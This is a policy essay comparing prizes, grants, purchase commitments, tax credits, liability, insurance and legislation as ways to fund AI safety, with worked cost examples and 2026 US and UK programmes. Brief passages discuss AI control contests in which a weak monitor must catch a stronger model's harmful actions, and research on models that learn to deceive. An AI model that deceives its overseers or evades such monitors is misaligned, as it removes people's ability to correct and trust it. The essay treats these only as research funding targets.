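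Prizes are better value than grants when teams know more about their own chances than the funder does, because weak teams won't enter. Grants are better when good teams can't afford to work for a year without pay. Delaney adds in *AI safety prizes* that prizes discourage teams from sharing early results, so several teams may waste money on the same dead end. Offering smaller prizes for partial results, on the condition that teams publish them, would help.

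A prize also needs a winner that judges can recognise. Delaney doubts that anyone can yet describe a solution to alignment in enough detail for a technical prize. A panel of experts could choose the winner instead, but contestants might then work on impressing the panel. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay in favour of large prizes, describes a contest that went badly. The prize organiser XPRIZE changed the rules midway, and many teams dropped out. Several of the remaining teams passed the published tests, but the judges failed them on subjective grounds and awarded no grand prize.

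A reader of the essay also objected that if a safety problem has a reliable score, AI systems may already be able to work on it without a prize. The author replied that AI does best when a score improves gradually, and that prizes should go to problems where the goal is explicit but nobody knows how to reach it. That is a fair answer, but it limits prizes to a fairly small part of the field. Grants are better suited to open questions, such as why models learn to deceive, because a useful answer might be one that nobody thought to ask for.

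### A purchase commitment for vaccines

The best-documented purchase commitment is for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion towards buying the vaccine (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020, *Advance Market Commitments*).

The pledge dealt with what economists call a hold-up problem. Once a company has paid for research and a factory, buyers can press it to sell cheaply because it can't recover that money. A company that expects this builds a smaller factory or none at all. To prevent this, the donors committed themselves before the companies invested.

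Poor countries needed about 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply a share of that for ten years secured the same share of the $1.5 billion, paid as a top-up on its first doses. In return, it could charge no more than $3.50 a dose. GSK and Pfizer each first promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the need, which secured each of them $225 million. Linking the money to capacity mattered because, with a plain subsidy per dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly.

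By 2020, three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. But in 2007 a vaccine for rich countries already existed and versions for poor countries were in late trials, so the money mostly paid for factories rather than discovery. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) finds that the best design depends heavily on how close a product is to being ready. The scheme is therefore weak evidence of whether a commitment could lead to the invention of a new safety method.

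Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, acknowledge that they don't know what would have happened without it. Their nearest comparison is the rotavirus vaccine, which donors bought over a similar period without a commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. The two vaccines may differ in other ways, however, and an outside review, *Unjournal Evals*, identifies testing the robustness of the estimates as an obvious next step.

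The donors may also have paid too much. Both companies stayed when the price fell to $2.90, which suggests that at least one would have accepted less from the start. Kremer and colleagues answer that offering too little is the worse mistake, because children then get no vaccine. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if there was only a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price. A government could make the same argument for an AI safety product, but it couldn't do the same calculation, since nobody knows how many lives or dollars the product would save.

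### What would a winning safety product have to do?

Delaney's best candidate for this kind of funding is hardware that helps outsiders check how a data centre uses its chips. The AI Futures Project has promoted one example, equipment that lets existing data centres run AI models but not train new ones. A government could promise to buy a set number of these devices from whoever first makes one that works. The table adapts the vaccine's conditions to such a device.

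| Condition | Vaccine | Device for AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| It works | Meets technical benchmarks | Hired experts try to train a model on the chips and fail |
| It doesn't get in the way | Safe for healthy children | Ordinary use of the chips slows by no more than a stated amount |
| Somebody wants it | Countries pay part of the price | Data centre owners pay part of the price |
| It stays cheap | At most $3.50 a dose | Price cap close to the cost of production |
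| There is enough of it | Promise of yearly doses | Promise to equip a stated number of chips |

Proving that the device works would be much harder than testing a vaccine, because attackers can study it and change their methods. If the specification allows at most 1% of attacks to succeed, testers would need to see about 300 independent attacks all fail to be 95% confident that the device meets it, and that confidence would cover only the kinds of attack they had tried. It would be wise to hold back part of the payment until the device had survived a year or two of real use.

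Delaney thinks AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model with harmful goals, could have a similar test. A monitor built on a weak model would have to catch harmful actions by a stronger one, with a stated reliability and a fixed computing budget. The organisers would need to keep replacing the stronger model with newer ones, because otherwise the winning monitor might work well only on outdated models.

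### Public grants for AI safety research

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total later reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 teams applied, the institute shortlisted 101, and 60 received grants. One group of economists is studying how rules, incentives and the design of an AI system's memory could shape its behaviour. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

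The average grant is about £450,000. That is substantial for a university team, but £27 million would cover only about six hours of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. By contributing to a common fund, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon share the cost of methods they can all use, which is one way to avoid the free-riding described earlier. They also help pay for research that may reflect badly on them, so they must not control which projects are chosen.

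The AI Security Institute first said that applications to the project would reopen in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now calls a similar programme "unlikely" this year and says to expect other academic grants. Universities can't easily build permanent safety groups with funding that may come only once.

The AI Security Institute also has smaller schemes. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and services from AI-related failures. Its Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 and, according to the institute's *Grants*, is intended for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is an additionality test, but applicants have an incentive to say they pass it. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its milestones. That gives the government some control over quality,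 but a small charity has to cover salaries until it is paid.

#### A programme that changed its mind

Britain's largest programme, *Safeguarded AI*, has changed direction twice in about six months. It has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of high-risk research. The original 2024 plan was to show that powerful AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper" that would let it act only within mathematically proven safety limits.

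The agency had set aside £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the machine learning this needed. It paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, then cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen no winner. Commercial models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the same abilities anyway.

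Funders rarely withdraw money because they have decided the work would happen without it. The decision looks right here, although it hurt the teams that had prepared bids. A prize or purchase commitment would have been much harder to withdraw, because contestants invest expecting the promise to be kept.

The second change was more discouraging. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also concluded that it had been wrong to think dangerous AI might not become openly available. It dropped a planned round of industrial projects and turned to cybersecurity, where eight new projects share £22 million. They use AI to write software together with a proof that it meets its security specification. ARIA has also invited further teams to work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks each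 system they produce. A successful attack is a clear result, so this part of the programme should be easier to evaluate than most alignment research.

Ammann counts "credible proof points" before the end of 2027 as success in the narrow sense, and expects other people to develop the most important uses later. That is reasonable for basic tools, but it will make failure hard to recognise.

#### The American programme

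The US National Science Foundation (NSF) took a more academic approach with its 2023 program, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $800,000 for smaller projects and $1.5 million for larger ones. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, recommended a $5 million contribution. NSF reported giving $10.9 million to 11 projects in the first round. Most concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or general machine learning methods. At least one, at Harvard, dealt directly with systems like ChatGPT.

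The rules for applicants excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system better at its ordinary tasks. No tax proposal discussed earlier has such a direct defence against paying for capability research. The exclusion works because expert reviewers read each plan before the foundation awards any money, whereas a tax office sees a claim after the work is done. The rules also excluded work on protection against deliberate attackers, which most AI safety funders would now want to include. The foundation has archived the call, whose last deadline was in January 2024.

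| Programme | Budget | Known awards | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | £27m | 60 grants of £50,000 to £1m | Closed; no similar round likely in 2026 |
| Systemic Safety Grants (UK) | At most £4m | 20 grants of up to £200,000 | Closed to applicants |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59m | Includes eight cybersecurity projects for £22m | Due to end in 2027 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $20m planned | 11 projects for $10.9m in the first round | Closed to applicants |

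Canada created an AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and the research organisation CIFAR manages part of the institute's research programme. The institute and CIFAR contribute to the Alignment Project, as does Australia's government.

Grants chosen by experts also leave gaps. *Industrializing a small field* finds that the Alignment Project's cryptography grants mostly cover watermarks, hidden backdoors and proofs that certain problems are hard, and that only one is explicitly for verification. Delaney considers verification hardware the most promising area for prizes, so governments could use both grants and prizes without paying twice for the same work.

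### What grants have done in other fields

The Alignment Project turned down 41 of its shortlisted proposals. Tracking those teams alongside the 60 winners would give some idea of what the grants changed, especially if the institute kept the reviewers' scores. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) used this method to estimate the effect of research grants on small American energy companies.

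The US Department of Energy ranks the applicants in each of its small-business grant competitions and funds as many as the budget allows, starting from the top. Howell compared companies just above the funding cutoff with those just below it. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10% to 19%. Winners also produced more patents and were more likely to earn revenue, and the effects were larger for companies that were short of money. A second grant of about $1 million, which earlier winners could apply for, had much smaller effects.

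Howell attributes the effect to companies using the money to build prototypes, which showed investors whether an idea worked. She found little sign that investors treated the grant itself as proof of a company's quality. For AI safety, this is a reason to prefer many small first grants over a few large ones, at least for start-ups. But the study measured money raised, patents and sales, not how much pollution the technology prevented. Similarly, a safety start-up can attract investors without making any AI model safer.

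Howell and three colleagues later studied two kinds of US Air Force competition. In conventional competitions, officials specified what they wanted. The Air Force had also begun to run open ones, which let companies propose whatever they thought it could use. Winning an open competition raised a company's chances of getting venture capital and further military contracts, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on either. This is useful evidence for AI safety, where officials often don't know what to ask for, though the open competitions also attracted younger companies that had worked less with the military.

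Grants to university researchers look less impressive in the same kind of comparison. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) found that a US National Institutes of Health grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7%. Many of the researchers who narrowly missed a grant probably found other money and carried on. The grant may still have been useful, by freeing another funder to support someone else. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) compared whole areas of medical research and found that an extra $10 million of public funding led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies.

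How much an AI safety grant adds therefore depends on who else would fund the work. A well-known alignment researcher whom the institute rejects may get money from a charity or a job at a developer, while an economist who has never worked on AI would probably go back to economics. By that reasoning, the Alignment Project's unusual mix of fields may be one of its better features.

### Public purchasing

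A government that buys AI can demand safety as a condition of the sale. Other customers also get a product that meets the requirement if the developer finds it cheaper to sell everyone the same one.

A government contract that requires a safeguard can also protect other customers, if keeping a separate version without it would cost the developer more than the business the safeguard drives away. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million to build and the contract would bring in $80 million of profit, so the developer builds it. Keeping a second version without the safeguard for everyone else would cost $20 million a year. If the safeguard would drive away only $5 million a year of other business, the developer puts it in every copy, but if it would drive away $30 million, the developer keeps two versions and only the government's has the safeguard. Protection against hacking should therefore spread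 more easily than a filter that makes a model refuse more requests, because it should drive away less business.

Some evidence suggests that public purchasing can change private markets. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet a green standard. Private developers in those cities then also used the standard more, and more local professionals trained in it. The training effect may matter most for AI, because if public buyers demanded independent safety tests, more people would learn to carry them out, and private customers could hire the same testers.

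However, software is easier to split into versions than a building is. Anthropic already sells separate models to American national security agencies. A government could make its condition cover every version by placing it on the company instead of the product, for example by buying only from developers that let outsiders test all their models.

Existing requirements for AI are mostly narrower. Under White House rules from 2025, American agencies must test AI before using it for decisions with serious effects on people, and monitor it afterwards. The rules cover how agencies use AI, so a developer can comply without changing what it sells to anyone else. The EU has model contract clauses for public buyers of AI, but using them is voluntary. The American military, which could be a very influential customer, has no standardised and enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, according to the Federation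 of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*.

A powerful customer can also push for fewer restrictions, as the US Department of War did in early 2026 when it fell out with Anthropic over the limits the company set on military uses of its models. Arbel cites the dispute to show how much federal purchasing matters even to a leading developer.

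### Does the Baldrige award return 820 times its cost?

Arbel's proposed presidential medal for AI safety is modelled on the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which the US government has given to well-run organisations since the late 1980s. The Baldrige award carries no cash prize, and Arbel cites an estimate that its benefits are about 820 times its costs.

The ratio of 820 to 1 comes from a 2011 report by the economists Albert Link and John Scott for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the award. They surveyed organisations that had recently applied. Much of the estimated benefit depends on the applicants' own estimates of what the same improvements would have cost them without the Baldrige programme. Link and Scott's 2001 report had put the ratio at 207 to 1. For that report, they extrapolated from a survey to about $25 billion of benefits across the economy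 and divided by costs of $119 million. The ratio is imprecise, since it rose from 207 to 820 when the method and sample changed.

Neither report compared applicants with similar organisations that did not apply. Managers who apply for a quality award probably care more about quality than most, and they may overstate what a programme they chose has done for them. It would also be hard for anyone to estimate what they would have spent without the programme.

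Arbel says the gains came mainly from improvements firms made while pursuing recognition, so the estimate doesn't really measure the effect of prestige either. The programme publishes detailed criteria for running an organisation, which anyone can use without entering. If those criteria led to most of the gains, a government could get much of the benefit by publishing a good set of AI safety tests, with or without an award ceremony.

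### Are workplaces safer because they join a safety programme?

Arbel's other example is the Voluntary Protection Programs of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Members get a flag and a listing on OSHA's website, and they are exempt from routine inspections. Arbel reports that their injury rates are about 50% below their industries' averages.

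OSHA made this comparison itself, and the programme's entry rules explain much of the difference. A workplace normally has to show that its injury rate is below its industry's average before it can join. Suppose half the workplaces in an industry have two injuries a year per 100 workers and the other half have six, so the average is four. If only the safer half can join, members will have an injury rate 50% below the average before the programme has had any effect.

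Joining may still help, because preparing an application could lead a company to fix hazards, and the wish to keep the flag could stop it from becoming careless. To measure this, OSHA would need to follow workplaces from before they applied and compare them with similar ones that didn't apply. GAO reported in 2009 that OSHA had not properly assessed the programme's effect, and that some members had injury rates above their industry's average. Members also have a reason to leave minor injuries out of their records, because they could lose their place if the numbers are high.

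A better-designed study of a different policy found a much smaller effect. California chose some workplaces for safety inspections at random, and David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) compared them with similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4%. Companies couldn't volunteer for these inspections, so the result doesn't depend on safer companies choosing to take part.

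An AI safety charter or medal would attract the most careful developers in the same way. If it also excused members from checks, as OSHA's programme does, and judged them on the incidents they reported, a developer could keep its status by searching less thoroughly for problems. Admission would have to depend on tests run by someone other than the developer, and officials would need each applicant's results from before it joined.

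## When are rewards better than rules, liability or taxes?

Rewards are better than rules when officials want something they can't yet describe, such as a new way to detect deception in a model. Once they can describe it, a rule usually reaches more developers and costs taxpayers less. Liability makes a developer compensate the people it harms, while a tax on risk charges the developer before any harm occurs. Both let the developer choose its own safety measures, but both require someone to put a price on the harm.

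### Testing a model before release

Suppose a developer can test a new model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The tests cost $5 million and delay the release by a month, which loses the developer another $40 million in profit. They lower the chance of a $2 billion accident by five percentage points, so they prevent $100 million of expected harm for $45 million. But the developer would bear only a fifth of the loss from an accident. Testing therefore saves the developer an expected $20 million, which is $25 million less than the tests cost, so it skips them.

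A 25% tax credit on the tests would pay the developer $1.25 million, which is too little to persuade it to run them, because most of the cost comes from the delay. A payment of just over $25 million would be enough, and so would a tax of that size on releasing an untested model.

In this example, a rule would need a penalty of more than $25 million. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, state laws on advanced models cap total liability for incidents at $1 million to $3 million, while a federal draft from June 2026 allowed up to $1 million per violation per day. The state caps are far too low, but the federal maximum for a single violation would reach $30 million after a month, which is just enough.

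A rule can also make testing cheaper for developers. Suppose $30 million of the $40 million is business that a slower developer loses to faster competitors. If a rule makes every developer wait a month, none of them loses that business, and testing costs each only $15 million. Each ends up $5 million better off than if nobody tested. Getting all five developers to test through rewards would take more than $125 million, because each could still gain $25 million by releasing early while the others waited.

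If courts made the developer pay for all the harm, testing would save it $100 million, so it would test without instructions from officials. But a start-up with $500 million in assets can't lose more than that, so testing would save it only $25 million and it would still take the risk. The people harmed would also have to prove that the model caused their loss.

| Instrument | Who pays | What officials must know | A developer that won't test | Effect on speed | US position, December 2026 |
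|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit or payment | Taxpayers | Which work counts as testing | Forgoes the money | Delay for those who accept | Credit proposed in 2025 |
| Rule | Developers and customers | Which tests matter | Faces a penalty or can't release | Similar delay for everyone | Three bills under discussion |
| Liability | Developers, after harm | What caused the harm | Pays if something goes wrong | Depends on fear of lawsuits | In the draft SAFE AI Act |
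| Tax on untested models | Developers that skip tests | How much to charge | Pays the tax | Delay, or fewer risky releases | Other AI taxes proposed |
| Compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | How much cover to require | Pays more or can't get cover | Delay while insurers check | Academic proposal |
| Legal protection | Possibly people harmed | Which standard earns protection | Keeps its full liability | Delay, then less legal risk | Exists in some states |

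### Arbel's case for starting with rewards

Arbel argued in April 2026 that Washington saw AI mainly as a race with China and that the industry had cast almost any rule as a European-style burden. A tax credit avoids that objection because no senator has to argue for restricting American companies.

He also argues that rewards could help create the standards that later rules need. Researchers don't yet know how to make current models safe, so a law written today might require the wrong things. If a government first pays for better tests, it can later require the ones that work. Courts could use the tests even before the government requires them. Under American negligence law, companies must take "reasonable care", and once most leading developers run a particular test, a developer that skipped it would find it harder to argue that it took such care.

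Arbel cites the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry created after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, as an example of safety norms that came before regulation. The example is weaker than it looks, because the institute developed alongside a federal regulator that already licensed nuclear plants and could shut them down.

 

Rewards could make later regulation harder to pass, so Arbel's claim that they "foreclose nothing" seems too optimistic. A company that is paid to test has a reason to oppose a law that would require it to test without payment, and legislators may feel less urgency once a programme exists.

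### How American politics moved in 2026

Arbel's political argument soon became outdated. Days before the June draft appeared, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (the most advanced ones), ArcaMax reports. The White House was still sceptical of strict requirements, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

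In July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits, according to *What They’re Saying*, from Rep. Trahan's office. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

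Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group behind the 25% tax credit, later asked for more than rewards. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI and other organisations called for compulsory independent audits and binding federal standards, which they described as the minimum (ARI, 2026). This doesn't mean ARI had given up on the credit.

Three stronger proposals were under discussion by December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them.

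| Proposal | Who tests models | Control over release | Support and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards | Democratic sponsor; summary published in November |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developer needs approval first | Democratic sponsor; announced on 3 December |
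| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | Models must meet government standards | Sponsors from both parties; still a draft |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, and it would let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Its sponsors also want civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

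None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. None is close to passing. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

The White House has set deadlines for its voluntary accord with six companies. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

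So rewards are no longer the only politically realistic option, though a binding federal law is far from certain.

### Paying for what the law already requires

A subsidy loses most of its effect on behaviour once the law requires the conduct it rewards. If five developers must each spend $5 million on tests, a 25% credit costs the government $6.25 million and produces no new testing. For the same reason, carbon-offset programmes generally refuse to pay for emission cuts that the law already requires.

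The subsidy can still help where the law doesn't require testing, or doesn't require it yet. The June draft covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so a credit could persuade smaller ones to test. It could also encourage developers to test sooner during a long wait like the SAFE AI Act's 18 months.

A government could subsidize only testing beyond the legal minimum. If the required tests cost $5 million and a developer spends $7 million on testing, a 25% credit on the extra $2 million costs $500,000, compared with $1.75 million for a credit on the full amount. Officials would have to know what the minimum costs, and developers would have a reason to exaggerate how much of their work was extra.

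A voluntary promise can reduce a reward's additionality even before a law requires the same behaviour. The six companies in the accord have already agreed to hire auditors, so a new credit for auditors' fees would mostly pay the companies for something they had already promised to do.

### Legal protection as a reward

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 rewards good cybersecurity with a legal defence. A business qualifies if it has a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If criminals then steal personal data and the victims sue for negligent security, the business can use the programme as a defence. The Act doesn't require any business to adopt a framework, and it doesn't block claims for breach of contract.

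The defence is worth only as much as the liability it removes. Suppose a business has a 2% chance each year of a breach that leads to a $5 million negligence claim, and the defence would defeat the claim 60% of the time. The defence is then worth $60,000 a year. A business that could qualify by spending $20,000 would do so, while one that needed $200,000 of improvements would not. The reward therefore appeals most to businesses that are already nearly compliant.

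Nobody appears to have shown that the Act reduced breaches. Its effect would be hard to study because businesses don't register for the defence and raise it only if someone sues them.

Some AI laws use the same idea. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers a violation through its own testing or substantially follows NIST's risk framework for generative AI. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first passed, offered a similar defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while following a recognised framework. The Texas defence is probably a weak incentive for leading developers, because the law mostly prohibits intentional misconduct and only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

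Federal proposals have gone further by offering immunity in return for disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their products. To qualify, developers would have to publish technical documentation, including the model's known limits. The protection wouldn't cover recklessness or fraud.

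An older law shields companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats. The June draft would have extended it to 2035, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This kind of protection is easier to defend, because the shared information helps other companies protect themselves and nobody injured by an AI system loses the right to compensation.

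#### Does immunity make companies careless?

Immunity can remove a developer's reason to exceed the required standard. Suppose the developer in the testing example has completed its tests and could add a $10 million safeguard that lowers the chance of the $2 billion accident by another percentage point, preventing $20 million of expected harm. A fully liable developer would buy it, but an immune one would not, because it bears only a fifth of the harm and would save just $4 million.

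Some evidence from medicine suggests that this happens. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty can't sue over their treatment but other patients can. Patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less intensive care. Their health was no worse by the study's measures, so the missing care may have been of little use. Expecting the same from AI developers would be risky, since doctors also answer to licensing boards and well-established professional standards.

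Evidence on disclosure is more encouraging. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) studied an American programme that reduces penalties for companies that report their own environmental violations. Companies were more likely to report violations when reporting gave them immunity from prosecution, and when regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Immunity for reporting AI incidents might therefore work best alongside inspections, because a developer that expects nobody to find a problem gains little by reporting it.

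### Taxes on risk

A tax and a subsidy can give a developer the same reason to test, but they have opposite effects on the size of the industry. Paying $25 million for each tested model makes AI development more profitable and may attract new companies, while charging $25 million for each untested model makes it less profitable. The tax is the better choice where adding competitors makes a race more dangerous.

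*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to share its costs and gains more fairly, and to pay for oversight. Paying for oversight may be the easiest to achieve. The June draft would have provided $100 million for the federal AI standards centre. A 0.2% tax on the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 would raise the same amount, even if it didn't change OpenAI's behaviour.

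Discouraging harm is much harder because officials must tax something they can measure. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Electricity is easy to meter, and taxing it makes sense if the problem is pressure on the power grid. But it's a poor measure of catastrophic risk, since a safety experiment and a dangerous training run can use the same amount. Exempting safety work would bring back the relabelling problem that tax credits have.

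Tax credits, like taxes, can pass through budget reconciliation, which Faivre and Cen count as an advantage of taxes over ordinary regulation. Politicians generally find it easier to offer a credit than to impose a tax.

### When would insurers pay for safety research?

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay part of the cost of a future accident now, through premiums. Officials wouldn't need to choose which tests earn a lower premium, but insurers would need to judge the tests well.

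Trout finds that insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes, audited companies and funded safety research. In other cases they have underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply only superficially and hide information. Insurance reduces harm only if insurers' supervision outweighs the carelessness that being insured encourages.

An insurer has more reason to fund research when it covers more of the market. Suppose the earlier method for detecting deception, which costs $10 million to develop, would lower expected insurance claims by $4 million for each of five developers. An insurer that covers all five would save $20 million, so it has a good reason to pay for the research. An insurer that covers two would save only $8 million, less than the research would cost, and its competitors would get the rest of the benefit without paying.

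Trout therefore prefers a single specialised insurer for the major developers, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. He would make insurance compulsory only for catastrophic risks and bar developers from using pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to insure itself.

Insurers also have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the limit of their cover. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, an accident that causes $2 billion of harm costs the insurer no more than one that causes $1 billion. For the worst outcomes, no insurer could pay and there might be nobody left to compensate, so insurance can't replace a power to stop a release.

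### What developers do without payment

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and no government paid for it. A subsidy for such delays would have paid Anthropic for something it was willing to do anyway.

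One company's decision is weak evidence of what its competitors would do. Senator Adam Schiff makes this argument about independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), where he says he wants a law requiring them at every company. The accord has the same weakness, since it covers only its signatories.

Many people in the industry seem to want coordination more than money. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This fits the testing example, where a common rule removed most of the disadvantage of waiting. But people who want coordination may not accept strict rules. Anthropic circulated a draft law that Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s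 weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Voluntary delays are also difficult to reward well. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay, during which smaller-scale research continued, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A government offering $10 million for each week of delayed training would have paid $60 million for those two or three days, even though Anthropic chose the delay without the money.
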